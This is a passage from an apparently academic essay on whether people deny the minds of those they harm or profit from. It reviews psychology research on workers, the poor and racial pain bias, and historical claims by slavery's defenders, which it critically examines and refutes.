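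The samples were also weak, since both papers relied partly on small groups of psychology undergraduates and the Serbian participants were teenagers at a single secondary school. Nobody can now repeat the 2006 experiments exactly, because Castano and Giner-Sorolla no longer have their list of emotions. Critics have also noted that the emotions researchers treat as uniquely human tend to be the kinder ones, so participants who credit a group with less tenderness and admiration may dislike it without thinking it less human. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference* set out to measure how large this confound is.

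### Replies to the failed replication

Defenders of the earlier findings could say that the new studies tested milder harm, because British readers did not learn that their compatriots had set out to kill anyone. The readers rated the harm in Lagos and in the garment industry close to the top of the scale, but people may well feel less guilty about harm that nobody intended.

Responsibility was also more diffuse. Someone who buys a cheap shirt shares the blame with millions of other shoppers, the companies and their directors, and can ease her conscience by remembering this without changing her view of the workers. The garment study may not have changed participants' sense of responsibility much, either. Those who had read nothing about harm still rated British responsibility at 62, not significantly different from either of the other groups. The harm was also still going on, so readers could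 resolve to buy fewer clothes. Nobody can undo a massacre, so people may be more tempted to change their view of the victims instead.

The British participants may also not have identified strongly enough with their country to feel threatened. Brennan and colleagues measured how responsible participants thought British people were, but not how much being British mattered to them. In an earlier study, *Ingroup Glorification, Moral Disengagement, and Justice in the Context of Collective Violence* (2010), Leidner, Castano and colleagues gave 306 Americans an article about soldiers who had tortured Iraqi prisoners to death. The soldiers were American in some copies and Iraqi in others. Participants rated how strongly the dead men's families had felt thirteen negative emotions, including anguish, fear and pain. Those who believed that the United States was superior to other countries attributed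 less suffering to the families (β = 0.22 on a measure of minimising it), while those who were merely attached to their country attributed more.

This fits the idea that a certain kind of national pride encourages denial. But Americans who thought their country superior played down the families' suffering just as much when the torturers were Iraqi soldiers, so guilt is unlikely to be the reason. They may already have had a low opinion of Iraqis. Across all participants, ratings of the families' suffering did not depend on which soldiers were to blame. Another experiment, in which 148 Americans read an article blaming either American or Australian soldiers, had the same result.

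The replies about intention and diffuse responsibility are reasonable and testable. A much larger sample of British participants could read again about the killing of Aboriginal Australians, while a comparison group read that someone else had caused the same deaths. Participants should also rate their own group. Brennan and colleagues found in all their Lagos conditions that people thought uniquely human emotions less typical of the group they were judging, as Castano and Giner-Sorolla had in their second experiment, but neither study asked whether participants would say the same of their own compatriots. Even if such a test succeeded, it would support only the narrower claim that denial follows guilt over deliberate killing, but not guilt over most of the harm that rich countries do today.

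### Easier ways to a clean conscience

People do protect their group when it has done wrong, but they can do so without denying that the victims suffered. In the experiments on torture, Americans demanded less justice when the soldiers were American, even though they thought the families had suffered just as much. On a seven-point scale covering punishment, apologies and compensation, they averaged 4.76 for American soldiers and 5.70 for Iraqi ones. *Morality shifting in the context of intergroup violence*, by Leidner and Castano, reports later experiments in which people who read about their own group's wrongdoing used fewer words about harm and fairness, and more about loyalty and authority, than people who read about another group's. A person who thinks in terms of loyalty and authority can admit that the victims were in agony and still feel that the soldiers did their duty.

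Guilt about what one's group has done looks like a weak cause of mind denial between humans, if it is a cause at all. The evidence for it comes from a few small experiments on emotions such as hope and shame. When researchers asked about fear, sadness or pain, which matter more to whether it is wrong to hurt someone, people attributed as much of them to their own group's victims as to other groups' victims. However, the participants had only read about the harm. None had harmed anyone in person, and at most they were customers of those who had. An employer who benefits from making tired people keep working has a more direct reason to believe that they are not tired.

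## Workers and poor people

An employer who wants longer hours for the same pay would find it convenient to believe that his workers do not mind. *Dissociations between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization in the context of labor exploitation* (Stanley and Kay, 2024) reports eight studies and two supplementary ones, with 5,923 participants in total, that tested whether exploitation and the belief that workers feel little cause each other. In the first five studies, participants objected less to exploiting workers who seemed to lack emotion and warmth than to exploiting other workers. They thought the unemotional workers could better endure what would make most people suffer, and this belief statistically explained the difference. How competent, dependable or likeable the workers seemed did not explain it.

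The later studies tested the reverse and found that participants saw exploited workers as more machine-like than workers who were not exploited. Both results held regardless of the job, the kind of exploitation, or the worker's race or gender. Stanley and Kay warn of a vicious circle in which exploited workers seem unfeeling, which makes people more willing to accept further exploitation.

Exploited workers could seem machine-like for any of three reasons. Profiting from workers may lead an employer to believe that they feel little, which would be the clearest case of motivated denial. Someone with no profit at stake may believe it to avoid the strain of sympathising, which is a different motive. Someone with no motive may infer it from the job, reasoning that people who put up with bad conditions cannot find them very bad.

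### Why a machine and not an animal

Stanley and Kay found these effects only for mechanistic dehumanisation. Animalistic dehumanisation, which means seeing workers as lacking self-control, rationality or civility, had no such connection with exploitation. This fits the finding by Gray and colleagues that people's distress at harming someone depends mainly on how much they think the victim can feel. People who see a worker as coarse and irrational can still believe he suffers, as an overworked horse does, but seeing him as a machine implies that he cannot.

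Even people who have nothing to excuse may compare workers to machines because of how the work looks. In 2017, Luca Andrighetto, Cristina Baldissarri and Chiara Volpato found that laypeople saw factory workers as more like instruments, and as less able to experience human mental states, when the work was repetitive, broken into small tasks and directed by others. For *Dirty jobs and dehumanization of workers* (2019), Valtorta, Baldissarri and colleagues asked 124 Italian students about 27 stigmatised occupations. The students associated jobs stigmatised as subordinate, such as waiting tables or answering phones in a call centre, most strongly with objects and tools, and jobs with a reputation for dishonesty, such as debt collecting and politics, most strongly with animals. The researchers asked how Italian society sees these workers, so the answers describe a stereotype that the students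 may not have shared.

*Of mice and machines*, a survey of 500 people, found that participants openly described immigrants as machine-like more often when the country had supposedly selected them for their economic value, as it does temporary foreign workers. Subtler measures showed no difference. People at the bottom of society, whom few think of as useful, tend to be compared to animals instead. In *Perception of mind and dehumanization*, for example, participants pictured the "lowest of the low" more as animals.

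Migrant workers complain of being used as machines. *'They treat us like machines'* reports that they described exploitation as including a kind of disposability that the International Labour Organization's indicators of labour trafficking leave out. But their complaint is about how they are treated, and an employer can treat a cleaner as a machine while knowing how tired she is.

### Judges who stand to gain

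Stanley and Kay's participants judged other people's workers, and their results can be explained more simply by inference from the workers' behavior than by motive. If a woman works unpaid weekends and says nothing, an observer may conclude that she does not much mind, forgetting that she may be afraid of losing her job. The participants might still have had a motive, since most people would like to think that their economy is fair, and most buy things made by badly treated workers. But Brennan and colleagues found that British readers attributed no less feeling to garment workers when the blame fell on British shoppers.

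Their results with disinterested observers are best treated as a baseline. To test whether profit has an additional effect, an experimenter could pay half the participants from the proceeds of a worker's extra hours and see whether they attribute less tiredness to the worker than those who only watch. Bastian and colleagues did something similar for meat when they led some students to expect to eat lamb.

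Research on power comes closer to an employer's position. In 2008, the psychologist Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues reported six studies of *objectification*, or treating people as means to an end. One compared business executives with business administration students, and the other five were experiments. Participants with power were drawn to people who could help them reach their current goal, whatever those people's other qualities. Participants with little power, or in a neutral condition, paid less attention to usefulness. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, subordinates may come to see themselves "in terms of what they can do for other people".

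Someone can choose people for their usefulness without holding false beliefs about their minds. A manager who chooses the best accountant for her team ignores his sense of humour and his grief for his father, but she does not deny that he has them. She probably pays close attention to the parts of his mind she needs, such as his judgement and patience.

It is also unclear whether power is responsible. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies of power, of which only 17 per cent had compared both high and low power with a control condition. Almost two thirds had compared high power only with low power, so they could not show which of the two produced an effect. Schaerer and colleagues then ran two large experiments, the second a preregistered replication of the first with different participants. High-power and low-power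 participants objectified others to the same extent.

They suggest that any unequal relationship makes both sides think about what they can get out of it. A clerk who sees his boss mainly as a source of promotion is then objectifying his boss, just as his boss objectifies him. Since the clerk is not exploiting his boss and has nothing to excuse, objectification looks more like a habit of pursuing goals than a way to ease guilt.

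The original studies have no direct replication in the atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a network that promotes open research. FORRT's page for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published them, lists 32 other findings from 2008, and 25 of these have failed at least one replication. Researchers often choose to repeat findings they doubt, so the share among all the journal's papers may be lower, but the record still gives some reason to doubt the original studies.

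The Labor Lab at Tufts University reports that managers who see workers in dehumanised terms do not accurately process evidence that abuse lowers productivity. This mistake loses them money, so the pursuit of profit doesn't seem to explain it. Their view of workers may instead protect their picture of themselves as decent employers, or they may have learned it from other managers. The finding doesn't show how managers came to hold this view, only what follows from it.

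### Hardened by hardship

Even strangers who employ nobody judge poor people in a similar way. *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty* (Cheek and Shafir, 2020) reports 18 studies in which people thought misfortune hurts the poor less than the rich. In the basic version, participants saw a photograph of someone called Jordan. Some read that Jordan's family often struggled to pay for food and rent, and others read that the family had always been comfortable. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how badly various events would affect Jordan, such as a boss's insults or a heating failure in midwinter.

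| Who judged | Whom they judged | Poor | Well-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | An adult | 6.03 | 7.90 |
| Online participants | A five-year-old | 5.70 | 7.79 |
| 44 chefs | A restaurant customer | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 89 social workers, some in training | An adult | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| 37 trainee therapists | An adult | 4.97 | 6.99 |
| 156 schoolteachers | A ten-year-old | 6.47 | 7.26 |
| 772 adults, representative of the United States | An adult, in events equally unexpected for rich and poor | 5.94 | 6.90 |

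In the study in the first row, a third group read nothing about Jordan's finances and gave a rating of 6.97, about halfway between the other two. Participants therefore seem to think both that poverty toughens people and that comfort softens them. The gap is large for psychology, but it falls to about half a standard deviation or less in the representative sample.

Cheek and Shafir found evidence against a general denial of feeling in poor people. When Jordan received good news, such as a compliment or a holiday at the beach, participants expected the poor Jordan to enjoy it more than the rich one would (8.16 against 7.41). If they had thought that poor people had dull emotions, they should have expected less joy as well as less distress. The assumption that poor people see trouble coming does not fully explain the gap in expected distress either, because the gap remained for events that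 other people had judged equally unexpected for rich and poor, such as a near miss with a speeding car.

Cheek and Shafir think people apply a rule of thumb that hardship breeds toughness. Participants also judged a middle-class person who had been through a lot to be less vulnerable than one who had not. Cheek (2024), in *Thicker-skinned but still human*, tested the rival explanation, dehumanisation, in four preregistered studies with several subtle and blatant measures of it. Participants thought misfortune harmed poor people less even when they attributed just as much humanity to them as to richer people. They also thought poor people had adapted more to hardship, and this belief partly explained the bias. Cheek measured this belief but did not vary it, so the evidence that it causes the bias is correlational.

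The rule is often wrong. Brief, manageable difficulty can make people more resilient, but Cheek and Shafir cite research showing that chronic stress and repeated trauma make later misfortune harder to bear. Their poorer participants did not expect to be less upset by the events than richer participants did. If anything, they expected to be more upset. A broken heating system is also worse for someone who cannot afford a hotel.

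A wrong belief that suits the rich might still be a motivated one. Cheek and Shafir point out that homelessness is easier to tolerate if people think the homeless suffer less from it than they themselves would. If that comfort produced the belief, richer people should hold it more strongly, since they have more to feel uneasy about. Across the studies, participants' own income and status had no consistent relation to the bias. Cheek and Shafir suggest that motivation could still explain this result if the rich hold the belief for comfort and the poor hold it because it gives their difficulties some meaning. The data do not require this explanation, and a shared rule of thumb explains the same result more simply.

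The professionals in the table might have had their own motives, since teachers and social workers deal with distress all day and may want relief from it. But the gap in their ratings was no larger than in the first group of laypeople, and among teachers it was smaller.

Other people can profit from the belief that poor people suffer less without having caused it. *People believe sexual harassment and domestic violence are less harmful for women in poverty* reports four studies with 3,052 participants, in which people thought abuse did less damage to poor women and therefore that these women needed less help. The same research group's summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, adds that people believe harassment does less harm in "blue collar" jobs. Sommers and Cheek, in *Noneconomic Tort Damages and Biased Beliefs About Vulnerability to Harm*, apply the point to American courts,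 which award money for pain and distress. A jury that thinks a poor plaintiff suffers less may award less, and the employer or insurer then pays less.

People apply the belief to physical pain as well. *New psychology research finds that poor people are perceived as being less sensitive to pain* (Dolan, 2021) describes a study in which participants thought lower-class people felt less pain, a stereotype that could affect the treatment lower-class people receive. Slaveholders' doctors made a similar claim about enslaved people, who brought their owners a much larger profit.

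### Needs that outsiders cannot see

Schroeder and Epley (2020), in *Demeaning*, studied a mistake about what people want. They noticed it in complaints about "Dignity Village", a settlement that homeless people founded in Portland, Oregon. When Portland decided to fund more villages with counselling and social programmes, one critic asked online why the city should pay for people to regain dignity when they "just need housing".

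Schroeder and Epley wrote a list of fifteen needs, from physical ones such as food and sleep to psychological ones such as self-esteem and a sense of purpose. Participants rated how important each was to a particular person or group. Relative to physical needs, they thought psychological needs mattered less to drug addicts and chimpanzees than to close friends or themselves. Two further experiments compared such guesses with homeless people's own answers and choices. Both students and charity donors underestimated how much homeless people cared about psychological needs.

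Researchers can rarely check a belief about someone else's mind this directly. Homeless people can say what matters to them, but pigs can't, so researchers studying beliefs about pigs can test only whether people handle the evidence fairly.

People seem to underestimate others' psychological needs more because they can't observe them than because they gain from denying them. Anyone can see that a person eats and sleeps, but only that person can feel their own wish for a purpose. If so, people should underestimate such needs in everyone but themselves, and participants did think that psychological needs drove their own behaviour more than identical behaviour by their peers. Self-interest is a poor explanation for this result, since students don't need to justify exploiting one another. It is also hard to explain by gain why charity donors misjudged the people they were giving money to.

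Employers could make the same mistake innocently and still benefit from it. Schroeder and Epley cite earlier work in which people thought others cared more about pay, and less about learning and challenging work, than they did themselves. An executive who believes this will see little reason to make a job interesting. Her workers may suffer because she has misjudged their ambitions, even though she hasn't misjudged their capacity for pain.

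### Sparing oneself the effort of caring

Sympathy can be a burden even for people who don't profit from others. A passer-by who lets herself imagine a homeless man's night may feel obliged to give him money or time, or may be miserable for the rest of the day. She avoids this if she believes he has little inner life.

The best-known evidence for this idea comes from brain scans. In 2006, the psychologists Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske scanned people who were looking at members of different social groups, using a theory that sorts groups by how warm and how competent they seem. Unlike the other groups, those low on both, such as homeless people and drug addicts, did not activate regions involved in thinking about other people, and they produced more activity in areas related to disgust. In 2009, Harris and Fiske found that participants also used fewer verbs for mental states when describing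 a day in the life of someone from one of these groups.

Low activity in a brain region is weak evidence of a belief. The viewer may not have stopped to think about the homeless man's mind, which is different from concluding that he has none. Harris and Fiske complicated their own finding in 2011. They reported that regions related to attention and to resolving conflict were more active for these groups, and suggested that people notice the mind and then actively deny it. That would be closer to motivated denial, but unease about staring at someone in trouble could cause the same activity. People can also sympathise with members of these groups when researchers ask them to.

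Daryl Cameron, Lasana Harris and Keith Payne tested the motive more directly in 2016. They found that participants attributed less mind to a stigmatised person when they expected helping that person to be exhausting. Neither profit nor the stigma alone can explain this. Inference might explain part of it, because participants may have assumed that someone exhausting to help was in a worse state and so less able to plan or control himself.

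In *Are Observers Differentially Motivated to Empathize with Stigmatized Targets?*, Vanbeneden, Woltin and Yzerbyt (2024) predicted that people would find it more demanding to empathize with groups that seem neither warm nor competent, and would avoid doing so more. They ran four preregistered experiments with 719 participants. In each trial of the first experiment, participants saw a man's occupation and then a face showing an emotion. They could either describe the face objectively in three words or take the man's perspective and write three words about what he felt. Half of the 80 people in the analysis saw refuse collectors, lorry drivers and baggage handlers, and the others saw economists, lawyers and computer engineers.

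A typical participant chose to imagine the man's feelings in just over a quarter of trials, and participants rated this as more demanding than describing his face. But they avoided it about as often for lawyers as for refuse collectors (p = 0.50), and found it no more demanding for one than for the other. The next three experiments compared low-ranked groups with others, including groups seen as both warm and competent, and again the group made no difference.

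People therefore seem to avoid the effort of empathy in general, which counts against the idea that they attribute less mind to the poor because of a special reluctance to empathise with them. The experiments did not measure mind attribution, though, and a refuse collector is much less stigmatised than a drug addict. Vanbeneden and colleagues also used a task, devised by Cameron and others in 2019, that excludes burdens such as giving money or time. Viewers were not asked to help the man in the photograph, whereas the lower ratings in the 2016 study came from participants who expected helping to exhaust them.

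## Slavery and beliefs about pain

Historians cannot run experiments on slavery, but they know when it began, spread, came under attack and ended, so they can check whether beliefs about the enslaved changed with people's financial interest in it. If they did, denial of enslaved people's inner lives should have appeared after slavery took hold, hardened when critics attacked it and faded after abolition. The first step is to establish what slavery's defenders denied, because much of what they wrote is about enslaved people's ability to reason and has little to do with pain.

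### What the texts denied

In his *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Such a person has reason "enough to apprehend, but not to have" it, so he can follow an order but cannot work out for himself how to live. Aristotle remarks that people use slaves and tame animals in much the same way, since both serve with their bodies. He denies slaves agency, but he accepts that they can be afraid and that they need some courage and self-control to do their work. He also criticises masters who only give slaves orders and never reason with them. Aristotle was answering critics, as he reports that some people already thought slavery rested on force and was unjust.

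Spanish scholars revived Aristotle's argument for natural slavery when Spain had an empire to justify. In 1550 and 1551 a panel of judges met at Valladolid to hear whether Spain could rightly make war on the peoples of the Americas to rule and convert them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had translated the *Politics* into Latin, argued that they were barbarians whom wiser people should govern, and that Spain could punish them for idolatry and human sacrifice. These two claims are hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to punish people for a sin unless they could have chosen otherwise. The Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas replied that the peoples of the Americas had cities, laws and arts, and therefore reason.

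The colonists preferred Sepúlveda to Las Casas. The historian Lewis Hanke found that the council of Mexico City voted in 1554 to send Sepúlveda jewels and clothing worth 200 pesos. But the council was rewarding an opinion he already held, and he had never been to America. Las Casas had lived off the forced labour of Indians in the Caribbean until he gave it up in 1514, so his interest did not determine his beliefs. He took much longer to object to the enslavement of Africans. For years he recommended bringing in African slaves to spare the Indians, which he later regretted.

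In the eighteenth century, claims about feeling became part of the argument about slavery. Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved more than 600 people during his life, wrote of Black Virginians in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that "Their griefs are transient", and that they felt their afflictions less and forgot them sooner. He thought them equal to white people in memory and much inferior in reason, though he offered their inferiority only as a suspicion.

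Jefferson's claim that Black people soon forgot their griefs comes from a passage explaining why he thought freed people could not stay in Virginia, not from a defense of slavery. His plan for gradual abolition would have sent young men and women out of the country and left their enslaved parents behind, and people who soon forgot their griefs would bear that more easily. Elsewhere in the book he called slavery "the most unremitting despotism", and almost thirty years later he wrote that whatever talent Black people had was "no measure of their rights". Since he did not think a lesser mind could excuse slavery, he did not need to believe in one to excuse it. But he went on living off enslaved people, and he may have found it comforting to suppose that they got over things quickly.

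Claims about physical pain came mostly from doctors. Benjamin Moseley, a British physician who had practised in Jamaica, wrote in *A Treatise on Tropical Diseases* (1787) that Black people bore surgery far better than white people. He said he had amputated the legs of many who held the upper part of the limb themselves. That may well be true, but he could not tell by watching whether they felt little pain or feared being punished if they struggled.

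The best-known claim comes from Samuel Cartwright, a Southern physician writing in 1851 for *De Bow's Review*, a journal that planters read. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, he described an illness he called dysaesthesia aethiopica. He claimed that people with it broke tools, cut up the crop while hoeing, quarrelled with overseers and seemed "insensible to pain when subjected to punishment". He compared a man with the disease to "an automaton or senseless machine", which closely matches what psychologists call mechanistic dehumanisation.

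Modern writers often quote Cartwright's phrase about insensibility to pain as if he meant all Black people. He meant nearly all free Black people who had no white person to direct them, and only those slaves who lived as free people did. This narrower claim was more useful to slaveholders because it blamed the condition on freedom and presented a well-run plantation as protection against it. Cartwright also mentions that overseers called the condition "rascality". They thought workers were wrecking things on purpose, while he attributed the same behavior to numb nerves.

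### The dispute over which came first

Historians have argued since the 1940s about whether racial contempt led to slavery in the Americas or resulted from it. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that it resulted from slavery. According to Janata Weekly's *The Enduring Importance of Eric Williams' "Capitalism and Slavery"*, he held that planters chose Africans because they were cheaper than white servants and, unlike them, could not run away and disappear into the white population. Planters had also used Native American and poor European labour, and in his account the doctrine of racial inferiority came later, to justify a system that was already profitable.

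The dates of laws are the main evidence for this order. The first Africans landed in Virginia in 1619, but the colony's assembly did not rule until 1662 that the child of an enslaved mother was a slave, and did not combine its slave laws into a full code until 1705. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the historians Oscar and Mary Handlin argued in 1950 that Black and white servants had much the same status until about 1660. Anthony Johnson, an African who arrived in Virginia in 1621, gained his freedom, owned 250 acres by the 1650s and kept a slave.

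Fields (1990) argues in *Slavery, Race and Ideology in the United States of America* that a slave's position needs little explaining where almost everybody is subordinate to somebody. But Americans had just declared that all men have a natural right to liberty, so they needed to explain why some men had none, and race gave them an explanation. Fields sees an ideology as the vocabulary in which people make sense of the life they are living, and she does not think that slaveholders made up race as propaganda. She also argues that people more readily see others as inferior by nature when they already see them as oppressed. People can make that inference without a motive, and Stanley and Kay's participants may have made a similar one about exploited workers.

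Winthrop Jordan's *White Over Black* (1968) is the main statement of the opposing view. Jordan showed that English writers had described Africans as heathen, lustful and close to animals before England had plantations. In 1640 a Virginia court sentenced two European runaway servants to four extra years of service and a third runaway, an African named John Punch, to service for life. Slavery also developed in New England, which grew no plantation crop. Jordan replied to the Handlins' claim of decades of equal treatment that too little evidence survives from 1620 to 1640 to confirm or refute it.

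The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Jordan accepted that the need for labour mattered, and he thought that slavery and prejudice had generated each other. According to a review by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History, he also dated a systematic ideology of racism to the last quarter of the eighteenth century, which is about when Fields would expect it. Contempt for Africans seems to have appeared early, well before a worked-out racist doctrine.

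Later work supports both halves of this. George Fredrickson argued in *The Black Image in the White Mind* (1971) that Americans rarely asserted in public that Black people were permanently inferior until the 1830s, when abolitionists forced slavery's defenders to produce a theory. Cartwright was writing in the middle of that campaign. Against Williams, David Eltis pointed out in *The Rise of African Slavery in the Americas* (2000) that European convicts and vagrants would have been cheaper than Africans to ship across the Atlantic as slaves, yet no European power enslaved them. Profit alone does not explain this, because Europeans already had firm ideas about whom they could not enslave, and those ideas did not protect Africans. Historians will probably never settle the matter, since the evidence on the origins of American racism is "fragmentary and ambiguous", as a review essay in the New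 York Review of Books put it.

Nearly all of this evidence is about rank. The judges who gave John Punch a heavier sentence held him in contempt, but we cannot tell from the sentence whether they thought he felt a whip less than his companions did. The texts about pain are few and come late. Moseley published in the year that British campaigners founded their committee against the slave trade, and Cartwright published a decade before the American Civil War. We would expect this order if the interest in slavery came before the beliefs about pain. However, a handful of books cannot establish a trend, particularly as doctors in the seventeenth-century colonies published little on any subject.

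Benjamin Rush, a Philadelphia doctor, held similar beliefs but campaigned against slavery. He publicly withdrew his claim that Black people were immune to yellow fever but, according to UNC Libraries' *Etiology and Genetics*, went on believing that they suffered less from it. In 1799 he published a theory that black skin was caused by a kind of leprosy, and listed insensitive nerves as one of the signs. He concluded that white people therefore owed Black people more humanity. His belief about yellow fever was convenient, since he had urged Black Philadelphians to nurse the sick during the 1793 epidemic. But he was plainly not looking for an excuse for slavery when he argued that Black people felt less.

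### What slaveholders relied on

Slaveholders' conduct is often better evidence of what they believed than their essays are. In 1669 Virginia's legislators explained that a court could punish a disobedient servant by adding years to his term, which was no threat to a slave who already served for life. They thought that only violence would overcome the "obstinacy" of many slaves, and declared that a master who killed one while punishing him had committed no felony. They therefore assumed that slaves had wills and that pain could make them obey.

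Cartwright knew this too. In the same article that describes slaves as insensible to punishment, he recommends whipping those who are sulky without cause, to stop them running away. He also warns that masters who frighten their slaves will lose them, tells owners to find out why a slave is dissatisfied and fix the cause, and advises giving each family its own house. A planter who followed this advice would have to attend closely to his slaves' fear, resentment and attachment.

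Advertisements for runaways depend on the same kind of knowledge. In 1769 Jefferson advertised in the *Virginia Gazette* for Sandy, a shoemaker who could also do rough carpentry and was something of a jockey. He warned readers that Sandy was "artful and knavish". Owners who placed such notices often guessed that the runaway had gone to find a wife, a mother or a child in another county. They were willing to spend money on that guess because they expected the grief of separation to last.

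Jefferson also relied on the lasting grief of the people he enslaved. In 1803 a young man in his nail-making workshop hit another with a hammer and nearly killed him. Jefferson wrote to his son-in-law that the attacker should be sold so far away that it would seem to the others as if he had died. Jefferson wanted the sale to terrify them, which could work only if they would mourn the man and dread the same fate.

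Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued in an 1852 speech that Virginia's criminal law amounted to an admission that the slave was "a moral, intellectual and responsible being". He said the state could execute a Black man for seventy-two crimes but a white man for only two. Southern states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which would have been pointless if slaves could not learn.

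Slaveholders recognized the skill, cunning, fear and attachment that they used every day in the people they enslaved, but in print they denied the capacities that would have condemned their conduct, such as self-government and lasting grief. Some philosophers argue that cruelty of this kind requires the perpetrator to see the victim as human, but a master can know that a man feels fear and pain and still believe that he does not really want his freedom, or that he loves his children less deeply than white parents do. This selective denial fits the economic model of the meat paradox, which suggests that an overseer will deny only what he can misjudge without risk to himself.

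A more cynical explanation is that some slaveholders didn't believe these claims and published them because they helped their cause. Interest would then explain what they wrote but not what they believed. This may be true of some pamphleteers, but it fits Jefferson poorly, because he published his doubts in a book that condemns slavery.

### Medical trainees in 2016

American slavery ended in 1865, so nobody now profits from believing that slaves feel little. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (2016), Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues tested whether white Americans still think that Black bodies are different, and whether such beliefs affect how much pain they attribute to Black people. Participants judged fifteen statements about biological differences, eleven of which the researchers counted as false. The table gives the percentage of participants who rated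 two of these statements possibly, probably or definitely true, and the average percentage of all eleven that participants rated this way.

| Group | Black people's skin is thicker | Their nerve endings are less sensitive | All eleven false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 adults online | 58 | 20 | 22 |
| 63 first-year medical students | 40 | 8 | 15 |
| 72 second-year students | 42 | 14 | 16 |
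| 59 third-year students | 22 | 0 | 5 |
| 28 residents (doctors in training) | 25 | 4 | 7 |

About half of the 222 students and residents accepted at least one false statement. This figure is famous, but it includes people who ticked "possibly true" for only one of the eleven statements, and three of those statements were claims that white people have an advantage, for example in hearing.

The trainees then read two invented medical cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and the other with a white patient. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. Trainees who accepted many false statements (one standard deviation above the average) rated the Black patient's pain 0.45 points lower than the white patient's. They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right treatment for the Black patient than for the white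 patient. Trainees who accepted few rated the Black patient's pain 0.48 points higher and were equally likely to recommend the right treatment for either patient.

The gap among trainees with many false beliefs comes from higher pain ratings for the white patient. Hoffman and colleagues found that ratings of the Black patient hardly changed with false beliefs. These trainees seem to have thought white people especially sensitive to pain, which is a bias but an unusual form of mind denial.

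In *Post-publication review* (2023), the sociologist David Weakliem used the published data to calculate average pain ratings of 7.622 for Black patients and 7.626 for white patients. The *New York Times* had nevertheless reported that the trainees "insisted that black people felt less pain". Weakliem also checked twenty heavily cited journal articles that mention the study and judged that ten described it inaccurately, mostly by citing it as evidence of a general racial difference in pain ratings or in real prescriptions. He thought the original result was weak enough to be a product of chance and flexible analysis.

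A replication of the online experiment has since failed, but it did not include medical trainees. In the original experiment, 92 adults imagined painful events, such as slamming a hand in a car door, happening to a Black or a white person. Those who accepted more false statements gave the Black person lower pain ratings than the white person, and the interaction was only just significant (p = 0.04). Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one main finding from each of 26 papers. They found no significant effect for this one with 503 participants, so FORRT's atlas records a failed replication.

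Findings from other studies differ on how general the bias is. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment* pooled 40 of one research team's studies, with 6,252 participants, and found that people see pain less readily on Black faces. *Racialized bias in pediatric pain* (Kissi, Van Ryckeghem and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in how much pain people saw in Black and white children, and no significant effect of false beliefs on those estimates.

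Hoffman and colleagues cite separate evidence of a difference in hospital treatment. In a study of emergency patients with broken limbs, 57 per cent of Black patients received painkillers, compared with 74 per cent of white patients, although both groups had reported similar pain. This does not prove that doctors think Black patients feel less pain, because doctors may recognise a patient's pain and still leave it untreated, for example if they doubt that the patient will follow instructions.

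### When the first motive has gone

Suppose that a first-year student today believes that Black people have thicker skin, a false claim passed down from slaveholders who found it useful. Like the boy whose parents tell him that fish feel nothing, she is misinformed, but her denial is not motivated, because she gained nothing by adopting the belief. She should still trust it less, because it came from people who had a reason to get it wrong.

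She may have other motives. Thinking that Black patients are tougher might make it easier to live with a health system that treats them worse. But Black Americans should have little or no such motive, and they share the belief. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, found that Black and white participants, including nurses, all assumed that Black people feel less pain. Their last two experiments traced the assumption to status and hardship more than to race. That looks like the rule of thumb Cheek and Shafir found in judgments of the poor, that a hard life makes people tough. If so, some of today's belief may not descend from Cartwright but come from people drawing the same wrong conclusion afresh from the disadvantages they see.

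Fields argues that no idea about race survives merely because earlier generations handed it down, and that people have to keep re-creating it in their own circumstances. On this view, it is more useful to ask what makes the belief seem plausible now than whether the slaveholders' motive persists.

In Hoffman and colleagues' study, third-year medical students accepted about a third as many false statements as first-years did, and none of the third-years thought Black people's nerve endings were less sensitive. The study compared different year groups at one time rather than following the same students, so the classes may have differed from the start. If medical training did cause the drop, ordinary teaching was enough to change the belief. That would be weak evidence that the students had little stake in it, because people do not usually give up a belief so easily when they have something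 to lose by it.

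## Whether perpetrators deny their victims' minds

When Jefferson sold a young man away to terrify the others in the nail workshop, he counted on their grief and fear. Several philosophers think much human cruelty works this way. In their view, people who harm others often rely on their victims' ability to think and feel, and sometimes hate their victims for what they believe those victims think or feel. If so, denying victims' minds can't be the usual way people bring themselves to do harm.

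### Cruelty that needs a mind

The psychologist Harriet Over (2021) collects several versions of this objection in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*. The philosopher Kate Manne points out that people kill rats but do not force them to simulate sex acts or make them watch other rats die. Nor does anyone kill a rat in public to warn the others. Torturers and lynch mobs have done such things to human beings.

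Humiliation works only on someone who minds how others see him. Blaming someone makes sense only if he meant to do what he did. People who want revenge usually want the victim to suffer and to know why. Anyone who humiliates, blames, or takes revenge on a victim is therefore treating the victim as a being that feels, intends, or both. Manne and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah extend the argument to insults. People don't keep telling rats that they are rats, so a propagandist who keeps calling people rats seems to know that they are not. The psychologist Paul Bloom adds that the comparison has force because people are not rats.

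According to The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021), Manne also thinks many dehumanisation researchers overstate how far recognising people as human leads us to treat them decently. Only a human being can be a traitor or a criminal, and people do terrible things to those they see as either.

The argument counts strongly against the idea that torturers think their victims feel nothing, but it is compatible with partial denial, such as Jefferson's claim that Black people's griefs soon passed. It also has little bearing on people who, like most shoppers, harm others without paying them any attention.

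### Over's seven challenges

Over's target is a pair of claims: that people see the victims of their group as similar to animals or objects, and that this weakens their inhibitions against harming them. She raises seven challenges:

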